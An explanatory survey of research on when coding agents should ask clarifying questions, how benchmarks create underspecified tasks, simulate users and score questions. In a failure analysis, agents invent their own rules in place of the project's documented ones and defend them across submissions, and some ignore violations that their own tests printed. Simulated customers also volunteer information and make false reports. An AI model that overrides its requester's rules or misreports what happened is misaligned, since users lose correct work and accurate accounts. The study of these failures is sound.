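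For example, suppose an agent is 70% confident in its reading, a wrong build would waste 60 minutes, and asking would take 3 minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong build would waste only 5 minutes, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes and the agent should guess. It should also state its assumption in its closing message, so the requester can catch a wrong guess before building on it. If a wrong build would waste 60 minutes but the requester is away for four hours and the agent can do nothing until she returns, asking would take 240 minutes, so guessing would lose less time.

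Whether an agent should ask depends on the time at stake as well as its confidence. If the requester is present, the agent should ask when it is less than 95% confident and 60 minutes are at stake, but with 5 minutes at stake it should ask only when it is less than 40% confident. Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that asked whenever their confidence fell below a fixed threshold, agents that asked a fixed number of questions, and agents that never asked. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

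None of those tasks involved programming. The agents guessed animals, diagnosed diseases, recommended flights and shopped online, and in several tasks they chose from a fixed list, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. A coding agent has to come up with the possible interpretations of a request itself before it can assign them probabilities. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also asks only when asking is worth more than acting immediately, but it has to estimate both values from a small sample of possible questions and actions.

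People seem to weigh the same considerations. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 people chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When participants had no idea whether the customer preferred cocktails or soft drinks, a long list of drinks made them more likely to ask, and a short one made them more likely to recite the whole list. In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following a request, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen that might have one, two or three. Whether there was any doubt affected their ratings much more than how serious a mistake would be. Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, though a third cabinet made no difference. Making a mistake more serious, for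 instance by replacing the cabinet with a door that the participant had to break down, added only about 4 points.

A coding agent can sometimes avoid both asking a question and risking a wrong guess by writing code that works under either reading of an unclear specification. For example, it could add a checkbox that lets the user choose whether to include cancelled orders. But the company then has an extra setting to maintain, and an agent that did this for every gap would produce a cluttered program.

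### Looking for the answer first

An agent with access to the project can also investigate. Suppose that a one-minute look through the code settles the matter 80% of the time, and that the agent otherwise asks a question that takes three minutes. Looking first takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 minutes, while asking straight away takes 3 minutes, so the agent should look first.

The same investigation is worthwhile in the other two invented cases, but there the agent should guess if it finds nothing. The table gives the expected time lost with each choice, in minutes, assuming that an unsuccessful investigation leaves the agent's confidence at 70%.

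| Invented case | Guess at once | Ask at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong build costs 60 minutes; the requester is present | 18 | 3 | 1.6 (then ask) |
| A wrong build costs 5 minutes; the requester is present | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 (then guess) |
| A wrong build costs 60 minutes; the requester is away for four hours | 18 | 240 | 4.6 (then guess) |

When little is at stake, investigating has only a tiny advantage, which disappears if the investigation takes more than 1.2 minutes. But in the table, a minute of the agent's time counts the same as a minute of the requester's. Most engineers would let an agent read files for several minutes to avoid one interruption, so the advantage of investigating is larger in practice than the table shows.

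A coding model can't keep searching forever, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can search for a missing detail, ask for it, or get on with other parts of the task. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there to find. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier searches fail, the chance falls to 14% for the third and 4% for the fifth. At some point another search is no longer worthwhile. That point depends on the burden of searching, waiting and interrupting the requester.

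Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent should sometimes ask before it investigates. If it has other work that does not depend on the answer, it can send the question and do that work while it waits. It can also search in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In the case of the absent requester, the agent lost 240 minutes only because it was assumed to be idle. With four hours of other work, it could leave the question for the requester's return and lose almost no time.

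An agent that works this way may ask more questions and still cost less overall, so Wang and colleagues advise against judging agents solely by how rarely they ask. A benchmark that rewards low question counts would penalise such an agent, though the measure is attractive because a program can compute it. Wang and colleagues also show that the right choice depends on what else the requester has to answer. If one engineer supervises several agents, each question may delay a more urgent one from another agent.

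The proofs assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and that the requester's answers are always correct. A real agent has to estimate how likely it is to find something in an unfamiliar codebase, and the person it asks may be mistaken. The rule is therefore more useful to a benchmark author than to the agent. The author knows where the answers are and roughly how serious each mistake would be, so she can decide before any run which gaps the agent should ask about.

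### What the rule leaves out

An engineer can usually throw away a bad code change, but an agent can also delete data, send emails or change a live system. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It tells models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also calls for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details, but to minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible ones.

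The cost rule can handle such cases with a very large L, but the result depends on tiny differences in the model's confidence. Suppose that wrongly deleting a database would lose 10,000 minutes of work and a question still takes 3 minutes. An agent that is 99.9% confident faces an expected loss of 10 minutes and should ask. At 99.99%, the expected loss is 1 minute and the agent should go ahead. It would be unwise to rely on a language model to tell those two levels of confidence apart. A fixed requirement to ask before destroying anything is safer because it does not depend on the model's estimate of p. Alternatively, the agent can make the action reversible, for instance by moving the files to a backup folder. That makes L small again, so a guess may be reasonable.

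The rule also treats each gap separately. Ten questions may each pass the test but together interrupt the requester more than they will tolerate, especially if the model asks them one at a time. On the other hand, one answer may settle several gaps or be useful again in a later task, which makes it worth more than the rule implies.

The most serious omission is gaps that the model never considers. If it considers only one reading of a request, then in effect p = 1 and the expected loss is zero, however large L is, so the model will go ahead and be right to by its own estimate. GPT-5 mini may have done this with the Git clone, although it could also have identified the danger and decided that a minimal version didn't need the check. The program would look the same either way, and a reader could tell which happened only from the transcript, if at all.

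### When the requester does not know the answer either

The rule assumes that the requester can answer, but sometimes she doesn't know about the gap either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of such tasks. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But according to the request logs, most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

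Asking her whether she really wants a retry would achieve little, because she hasn't seen the logs. An agent that reads them first can avoid the double charge without asking anything. It can also ask her a much better question, such as what to do about customers who have already paid.

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks by converting fully specified ones. Human experts reviewed every task to make sure that the project contained enough evidence to infer each requirement, but that no file stated it outright. GPT-5.6-Terra plays the owner, whose first message covers at most two of the five requirements, and none in 39% of the tasks. It has instructions to answer "I do not know" when a question goes beyond what the owner has learned.

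Liu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. In the Literal condition, they told the model to treat the owner's message as the complete specification and infer nothing more. In the Partial condition, they gave it the same message but told it to treat the message as evidence, inspect the project, run experiments and ask when necessary. In the Full condition, the message stated all five requirements. If a submission failed in the Literal or Partial condition, the owner described one visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the model could try again, up to four submissions in all.

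The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four submissions | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
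| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

On the first submission, every model's success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower in the Partial condition than in the Full condition. On the software tasks alone, success rates fell from 80–97.5% to 5–40%. These figures make the models look worse than a count of individual requirements would, because missing one requirement out of five counts as failure. The eight models met 42% to 69% of the requirements on the first submission in the Partial condition, compared with 84% to 94% in the Full condition, which is still a large drop.

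The Full condition deals with much of the fairness problem in the Git case. It shows that the models could usually build the software when they knew what it had to do, so most of the difference comes from the missing information. An engineer can make the same comparison on a private task by running it once with her rough request and once with the gaps filled in. If an agent fails both versions, it may be unable to do the work.

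Feedback from the owner helped the models meet more requirements, but they still missed many. When she complained about unmet requirements after the first submission, the eight models met 37% to 59% of them on their next attempt. They fixed at most 18% of the remaining requirements before she complained about them. Agents often fixed only the case she had described and still violated the underlying rule in other cases.

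The researchers also read 100 failed Partial runs from all 12 models tested, including four small ones that rarely succeeded under any condition. In 25 runs, the agent invented its own rule instead of following the one the project documented, and defended it over several submissions. In 21, a test the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent never corrected it. In another 10, the agent built what the owner mistakenly believed was right, even though the records contradicted her. Only 5 runs failed mainly because the agent never tried the decisive experiment. An agent therefore needs to act on what it finds, as well as investigate.

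Requiring a plan did not improve first-submission success. Liu and colleagues gave three models a separate planning phase in which they could read, experiment and question the owner but not edit anything. Success fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3, and stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan.

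The study provides little evidence about whether models ask good questions, because the missing answers are always in the project and its simulated owner rarely has them. It also tested no Claude or Gemini models. To see how often real requests have such gaps, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. In 56 of them, the first message left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that those users added later.

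That share is probably too high. The annotators knew how each conversation had turned out, which makes a requirement look more predictable than it was. They also counted evidence that appeared only during the work, such as error messages, so an agent could not have found all of it at the start. Even by their count, the agent could not have inferred the other 48% of requirements and would have had to ask the right question or wait for the user to bring them up.

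## How can a benchmark score the questions a model asks?

A resolve rate gives the same credit to an agent that asks about a missing requirement and to one that guesses it correctly. An agent that asks an excellent question and then makes an unrelated coding mistake gets no credit. To measure how well an agent asks questions, a benchmark has to score the questions separately and compare runs with and without answers.

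### Writing the gap list

The author starts with finished code, a full specification and tests that the code passes. She then lists the gaps that shortening the specification will create. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that would also suit private tasks. Each entry gives the gap's type (missing, ambiguous or contradictory), a description, the answer, and several ways to ask for it. A private benchmark's author can add the notes described earlier on where the answer is and whether a wrong guess would make her reject the work.

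In an invented example, the request is "Add a monthly invoice export for our accountant." The author plays the owner (the person who wants the export), and her gap list has five entries.

| Gap | Answer | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does an invoice belong to the month of issue or the month of payment? | Payment; only the owner knows this | Critical |
| Should the export convert dollar amounts to euros? | Yes, at a fixed rate of 0.90; only the owner knows this | Critical |
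| What format should the file have? | The format of every other export in the project | Answerable from the code |
| In what order should the columns appear? | Any sensible order | Harmless |
| What should the file be called? | Any sensible name | Harmless |

Her hidden tests include an invoice issued in March but paid in April, and an invoice in dollars. A good agent would ask about the two critical gaps, find the file format in the code, and choose the column order and file name itself.

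Trinh and colleagues accept only critical gaps that an agent cannot close alone. Each gap must be realistic, prevent a correct result, have one definite answer, and leave too many possibilities for the agent to find that answer by guessing or searching. It must also fit naturally into the task, and its answer must appear nowhere else. The gaps must be independent, so that the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to another. In the invoice task, the answer about dollars would break this last rule if it mentioned "the exchange rate on the day of payment", because the agent could then infer which date matters.

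These criteria make scoring cleaner, but a private benchmark can still include a few gaps that the agent can fill by reading the code, as the invoice list does. Those gaps test whether the agent checks the code before it asks a question.

### Removing the details

The benchmark author now needs a shorter request. Two doctoral students made the 419 unclear programming exercises in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solely by deleting one to three details from each original. They wrote a question and answer for each deletion, then checked that the request still read naturally, that the remaining text did not supply the missing detail, and that the answer restored the original meaning.

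*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting details from a task with making them vaguer. One task asked for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gave an exact colour code. The researchers could delete the colour, or ask instead for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks after deletions and 19.2% after replacements like "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail more easily than a vague phrase, and that the vague phrase can lead it to make a wrong assumption confidently. A benchmark author who mixes the two methods should therefore record which one she used for each gap.

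An engineer who saved her original rough request can skip this step and use that request, which is also likely to be more realistic. *Ambig-SWE* used GPT-4o to shorten complete GitHub issues, and the shortened versions contained fewer code snippets, error messages and links than issues that people had left unclear themselves. A real request may be badly incomplete and still include an error message that leads the agent to the answer.

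Removing a detail can also produce a different task that is perfectly clear. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", no sensible agent will ask about age. Pu and colleagues catch such cases by running agents on the shortened task several times and recording which of the task's checks each run passes:

- If every run fails, the gap is "outcome-critical".
- If some runs succeed but the results vary, it is "divergent".
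- If every run succeeds, it is "benign".
- If every run fails in the same way, an LLM judge decides whether the agents correctly did what the shortened request asked. If so, the researchers discard it as a new task.

An author can use the same trials to check her own labels. If half the runs fail because of a gap she labelled harmless, such as the file name, either the label is wrong or her tests are too strict. But the labels depend partly on the model, since a gap that is critical for one model may be easy for another to fill. Pu and colleagues labelled some tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, as outcome-critical. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of these tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

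### Three conditions and a control

The author then runs each model under three conditions, which *Ambig-SWE* calls Full, Hidden and Interaction:

1. The agent gets the full specification and cannot ask questions. This shows whether it can do the work.
2. It gets the reduced specification and still cannot ask. This shows how often it succeeds by investigating or guessing.
3. It gets the reduced specification and can ask questions, which someone answers. This shows how much it gains from asking.

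The model, harness, starting code and hidden tests stay the same in every condition. The difference between the first two scores shows how much questions can improve the result. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without answers and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the answers. A private benchmark can use looser limits, but a task with the same score in the first two conditions is little use for measuring the value of asking.

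The instructions need careful wording because they can prompt the agent to ask when it should decide that for itself. In one experiment, *Ambig-SWE* required the models to ask, since most of them otherwise went straight to work. That experiment measured how well the models used the answers, but not whether they would have chosen to ask. Pu and colleagues left the choice to the agent, but told it that the task "may be missing critical information", a hint that few real requesters give. A neutral sentence saying that the owner is available for questions would be closer to ordinary work.

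The author also needs control tasks, which have complete specifications but still let the model ask questions. Without them, a model that asks about everything would seem good at spotting unclear specifications. *Ambig-SWE* used the original, complete issues as controls. The controls should resemble the unclear tasks in length and style, because otherwise a model could do well just by asking whenever a request is short.

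A benchmark should count questions from the whole run, since some gaps in the request become visible only after the agent has started work. Trinh and colleagues tested this on database tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the request and could ask questions but had no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

### Answering by hand or with a simulated user

The engineer can answer the questions herself. She knows the work, understands unusual phrasing and will recognise a good question that she had not expected. But she has to be available during every run, and ten tasks run three times each, with two questions per run, would interrupt her 60 times for every model she tests. She may also explain more to the fifth model than she did to the first, because by then she has heard most of the questions. She can limit this inconsistency by pasting her answers from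 the gap list.

A simulated user makes large experiments possible because no one has to wait for a person to answer the model's questions. Published simulated users differ in how they find an answer and in what they reply when they have none.

| Source | How the simulated user finds an answer | Reply when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A program looks for keywords and returns a stored answer | It has no specific requirement, so follow standard practice |
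| Fang and colleagues | A language model matches the question to the list three times and the majority decides | There is no ambiguity on that point |
| Trinh and colleagues | A language model matches the question to the list and returns a stored answer | "irrelevant question" |
| *Ambig-SWE* | A language model reads the full issue and writes an answer | It does not have that information |
| Pu and colleagues | A language model compares the full and reduced requests and writes an answer | Use your best judgement |

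Stored answers are the same for every model and cannot accidentally reveal a second gap in the specification. A language model that writes its own replies is better at answering questions that cover several points, but it can go wrong in more ways.

The replies in the last column affect what the agent does next. "Follow standard practice" encourages it to guess, and "irrelevant question" may discourage it from asking again. Fang and colleagues' reply can also be false, because a question that matches nothing on the list may point to a gap that the author overlooked. "I haven't decided that" is safer because it doesn't deny the gap or suggest an answer.

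*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) models its simulated user's behaviour on real coding sessions. The user inspects the agent's work, criticises it and introduces the missing requirements bit by bit. This design suits a test of how agents handle a changing conversation, but it is less useful for scoring questions because the agent eventually hears every requirement whether or not it asks.

### How simulated users go wrong

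A simulated user can refuse a fair question because it doesn't recognise the wording. Li and colleagues checked their keyword lookup by having GPT-4o independently judge 200 conversation turns. The two agreed on 96.5% of them, but the lookup missed five of the 89 questions GPT-4o considered valid, or about 6%. It tended to miss questions with unexpected phrasing, such as "data hygiene" for the handling of empty values. Fang and colleagues compared their language-model matching with human labels and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, and the measure corrects for chance).

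A simulated user that writes freely is more likely to say too much. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened a conversation by giving its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to request.

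Such leaks are hard to see in the final score. On average, they changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points, but the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful conversations with a talkative simulated customer. A benchmark that counts questions would therefore give the agent less credit because the customer had made asking unnecessary.

Simulated users also make false statements. In another conversation, the customer said it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did. A coding agent could receive a similarly false report about what happened when the owner tried its program. An LLM judge graded most of this evidence, and one of the researchers checked only a sample by hand, so the rates of these faults are less certain than the types.

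Comparisons with real people support this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to give more information at the start and complain less when the agent made mistakes. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to coding. They recommend repeating a small part of any simulated test with real users, on both easy and hard tasks, to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

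The bias can also work against the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult shopping tasks and too bad on hard ones. The agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. A benchmark author should therefore choose one simulated user, record its exact version, and rerun the models already tested if she replaces it.

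Standard checks may miss these faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users. They based these users on real sessions in which people and agents built things such as web applications and games. The faults included stating all the requirements at the start, approving broken work and favouring one agent. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies caught at most six of the ten, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they developed it with these faults in mind.

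An author can run a simpler check before testing any agent. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice, tries four kinds of message on its simulated clients. For the dollar amounts in the invoice task, they might be:

- Direct: "Should I convert dollar amounts to euros?" The simulated user should give the stored answer.
- Indirect: "What should the accountant see for a customer who pays in dollars?" It should give the same answer.
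- Broad: "Exports get complicated with several currencies." This mentions the topic without asking for anything, so the simulated user should reveal nothing.
- Withheld: the direct question again, after the author has deleted the answer from the simulated user's instructions. It should admit that it doesn't know.

Running each message several times would also expose inconsistent answers. For a small private benchmark, it is probably safest to store the answers, use a language model only to match questions to them, and have the engineer read every question that had no match.

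### Scoring one run

Suppose an agent working on the invoice export asks four questions, one per turn. It asks about the file format, the date, the column order and then the file name, but never about dollars.

The first measure is coverage, the share of important gaps that the agent asked about:

coverage = critical gaps asked about / all critical gaps

Here it is 1/2. Li and colleagues' Key Question Coverage has the same form, and Trinh and colleagues call theirs recall. Coverage alone rewards an agent for asking everything it can think of, so the author also needs the share of questions that were useful:

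useful share = questions that address a new critical gap / all questions asked

Here it is 1/4. The question about the file format does not count because the agent could have found the answer in the code. Trinh and colleagues use a similar measure, called precision, and combine it with recall into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invoice run has an Ask-F1 of 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or 33%. Agents that ask about everything get a low score. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent that covers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

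The benchmark's author has to decide what counts as one question. If an agent puts ten requests in one message and she counts the message as one question, the agent can appear perfectly precise. Fang and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one question per turn. In a more natural setting, she can count each decision the agent requests as a question and record the number of messages separately, since each message interrupts the user.

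Other measures deal with speed. Li and colleagues' Average Turns to Clarify takes the turn in which the agent closed each gap and averages over the gaps it closed:

Average Turns to Clarify = sum of the turns in which gaps were closed / number of gaps closed

The invoice run scores 2, because the agent closed its only critical gap on the second turn. Lower is better, but the average leaves out gaps that stay open, so an agent that closes one gap on the first turn and misses four others gets the best possible score of 1. Li and colleagues add Efficiency-Adjusted Recall, which gives each closed gap a credit of 1/log₂(turn + 1) and divides the total credit by the number of gaps, open or closed. A gap earns 1 if it is closed on the first turn, 0.63 on the second, and 0.5 on the third.

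Fang and colleagues' Turn-discounted Key Question Rate uses the same credits but divides them by the best total possible in the turns the agent used:

Turn-discounted Key Question Rate = Σ hᵢ/log₂(i + 1) / Σ 1/log₂(i + 1)

In the upper sum, i runs over all n turns in which the agent asked something, and hᵢ is 1 if the question on turn i covered a new key gap and 0 otherwise. The lower sum stops at n or at the number of key gaps, whichever is smaller. The invoice run scores 0.63 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.39. Because the lower sum never runs past n, an agent that asks only one question gets a perfect score if that question covers a key gap, however many gaps remain.

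Fang and colleagues cover this weakness with a second measure, Optimal Round Adherence. It compares the number of rounds used, n, with an ideal number, K, which is one round per key question plus one for writing the code:

Optimal Round Adherence = exp(−(n − K)² / 2σ²), with σ ≈ 0.425K

The score is 1 at the ideal number and falls to 0.5 when the agent is off by half of K. For the invoice export, K is 3, and the agent used five rounds. The score doesn't depend on what the agent asked, so the agent would have scored 1 by asking two useless questions.

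The table compares the invoice run with one in which the agent asks only about the date and then writes the code.

| Measure | Four questions, one useful | Only the question about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Useful share | 25% | 100% |
| Ask-F1 | 33% | 67% |
| Average Turns to Clarify (lower is better) | 2 | 1 |
| Efficiency-Adjusted Recall | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Turn-discounted Key Question Rate | 0.39 | 1.00 |
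| Optimal Round Adherence | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The second run is clearly better for the owner, who answers one question instead of four. But the export will still be wrong unless the agent guesses the rule about dollars, even though three of the run's scores are perfect (the useful share, Average Turns to Clarify and Turn-discounted Key Question Rate). Coverage and the useful share are the easiest to interpret, and those two plus the number of messages are enough for a small benchmark.

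The control tasks provide one more measure:

needless-question rate = control runs with at least one question / all control runs

If an agent asks a question in 6 of 30 control runs, the rate is 20%. The author should read those six questions before she counts them, because a specification she believed was complete may still have a gap.

### Scoring the whole benchmark

Suppose the author has ten such tasks and runs each three times under every condition, which makes 30 runs per condition. The agent succeeds in 24 runs (80%) with the full specification, 12 (40%) with the reduced one, and 18 (60%) when it can also ask questions. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that questions restored:

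recovery = (score with questions − reduced score) / (full score − reduced score)

This gives (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 50%. If the agent asked an average of two questions per run, the gain per question is:

gain per question = (score with questions − reduced score) / questions per run

That is 20/2, or 10 percentage points. With so few tasks, both figures are rough.

Published figures for "recovered" performance may be calculated differently. *Ambig-SWE* divides the score with questions by the full score, which would give 75% (60/80) for the invented benchmark. An agent that never asked anything would still count as having recovered 50% (40/80). The same study's improvement of up to 74%, mentioned earlier, is the increase relative to the score without questions. Readers need to check the denominator before comparing these figures.

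Pu and colleagues' Gain/Q has a similar complication because it divides the gain by the total number of questions across all runs. A gain of 23.3 points from 186 questions becomes 0.13, and the invented benchmark's 20 points from 60 questions would become 0.33. Running every task twice as often would halve the figure even if the agent behaved the same. Dividing by questions per run avoids this.

Gain per question also needs to be read alongside recovery. An agent that asked one question in every ten runs and gained 2 points would score 20 points per question, twice as much as the agent in the example, but would recover only 5% of the lost performance.

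Pu and colleagues, like Trinh and colleagues, generally count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, which rewards guessing. If a gap has two equally likely answers, an agent that picks one at random has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three runs. An author who wants to know whether an agent can be trusted with an unclear request should count every run, as the example does.

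### Questions the author did not expect

All of the question measures depend on the gap list, so a question earns no credit if it reveals a gap the author hadn't noticed. Suppose a second agent asks her about the date and then adds, "If a customer pays half in March and half in April, which month gets the invoice?" She had never thought about part payments, so her hidden tests don't cover them either, and the question earns nothing even though it may be the most valuable one in the benchmark.

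Independent reviewers can reduce this problem. Every task in HiL-Bench went through five or six rounds of human review. Someone writing a private benchmark could at least ask one colleague to read the short request and write down what they would want to know. But a colleague can overlook part payments too, and an agent that has just read the payment code may be more likely to notice them.

The author therefore has to credit such questions after the runs. She can collect the unmatched questions from all the models, hide which model asked each one, and apply a rule she wrote before the runs. A suitable rule is to credit a question if the code did not answer it and a wrong guess would have made her reject the work. If the question about part payments meets this rule, part payments become a third critical gap.

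This changes the scores of every model she has tested. The second agent's useful share rises from 1/2 to 2/2, and its coverage from 1/2 to 2/3. The first agent's coverage falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its run is the same. She can recalculate useful share and coverage from the old transcripts, but she needs new runs to measure recovery and gain per question, because the agents never received an answer about part payments and no test covered them.

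Revising the list after the runs also makes the grading less objective. A persuasive question can make an unimportant detail seem critical, and a grader who has already seen the results may be more generous to a model she likes. The models she tests first also influence the list she uses to grade later ones. She can show these effects by reporting scores from both the original and revised lists, along with the questions that account for the difference.

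## Do models notice that a short coding task is unclear?

The first tests of clarifying questions used exercises that take only a few lines of code to solve. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) took HumanEval, a public set of 164 small Python problems, and rewrote them by hand to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, sometimes two of these at once. This gave 762 unclear versions. It then told five models to reply with either code or clarifying questions. GPT-3.5 replied without code to only 14% of the problems, and the best model, DeepSeek Chat, to 38%. GPT-3.5's rate was 32% on incomplete problems but only 6% on ambiguous ones. Ambiguity was also hard to create. Shortening "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" often left the problem clear, because its examples still showed the order.

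Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduce longer problems to one sentence each. A simulated user commented on each attempt, and the model could revise its code over up to five rounds. On one set of problems, the rankings of some of the ten models differed by four places from their rankings on the complete versions. But the simulated user commented without being asked, so the experiment measured how well models use information, not whether they notice they need it.

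### Detecting missing information in a real project

*Ambig-SWE* first appeared in February 2025. The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests six models on real projects. It treats three skills separately: noticing that information is missing, asking for it and using the answer. Its 500 tasks are the shortened SWE-bench Verified issues described earlier. GPT-4o shortened them, with a prompt to write summaries that an agent could understand but not solve. The agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

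When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. In the detection test, each agent therefore received an instruction about asking, along with either a complete or a shortened issue. The neutral instruction was to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. The strongest instruction stated that the agent's success depended on having all the relevant details. The table gives the share of issues on which each model asked at least one question.

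| Model | Complete issues, neutral | Shortened issues, neutral | Complete issues, strongest | Shortened issues, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that can tell the two kinds of issue apart should rarely ask questions about complete issues and often ask about shortened ones. Llama 3.1 asked about both equally often, so its questions can't show whether it noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, classifying 89% of issues correctly under the strongest instruction, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% under an instruction of medium strength. No other model got above 69%, and guessing would give 50%.

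The test was easy in that the shortened issues were abstract summaries with few code snippets or error messages, so a model could have told them from the complete ones by style alone. Most models still failed it. However, the test may be too strict, because it counts only questions from the first three turns. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would be recorded as missing the gap. According to *Ambig-SWE*, models that don't ask early rarely do so later, but the Claude Sonnet models do tend to read code before asking.

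### Asking for the information and using it

In the other two tests, the instructions told the agent that the user had hidden details and required it to ask for them in no more than three exchanges. Llama 3.1 asked an average of 2.6 questions per issue, Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0. Qwen had never asked questions voluntarily, and even when required to ask, it needed an extra instruction to write its questions before doing anything else.

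To estimate how much each model learned, the researchers used another model to turn the text of the task into a list of numbers before and after the conversation, then measured the distance between the two lists. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with a third fewer questions. Llama 3.1 scored only 0.101. On one issue, it asked whether there were any known workarounds, which the simulated user couldn't answer. On another issue, both Claude Sonnet models asked which method was failing and got its name. They usually explored the project first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder also asked for details that were in the code. The distance is a crude measure because it increases with any new information, useful or not. The researchers had a language model list the details missing from each shortened issue, but they didn't score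 the questions against those lists.

All six models resolved more issues with answers than without them, but fewer than with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on complete issues, the two older Claude models about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The largest relative gain from answers was 74%.

These gains may be partly due to extra help. The simulated user also knew which files the agent had to change, and the complete issue did not always include that information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of issues when it had obtained the file names and 37.9% when it had not. This gap may overstate the benefit of asking, because the model chose when to ask for file names, and the 9% of issues for which it got them may have been easier to begin with. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the file names (52.4% against 55.4%), and sometimes searched for a file the user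 had just named.

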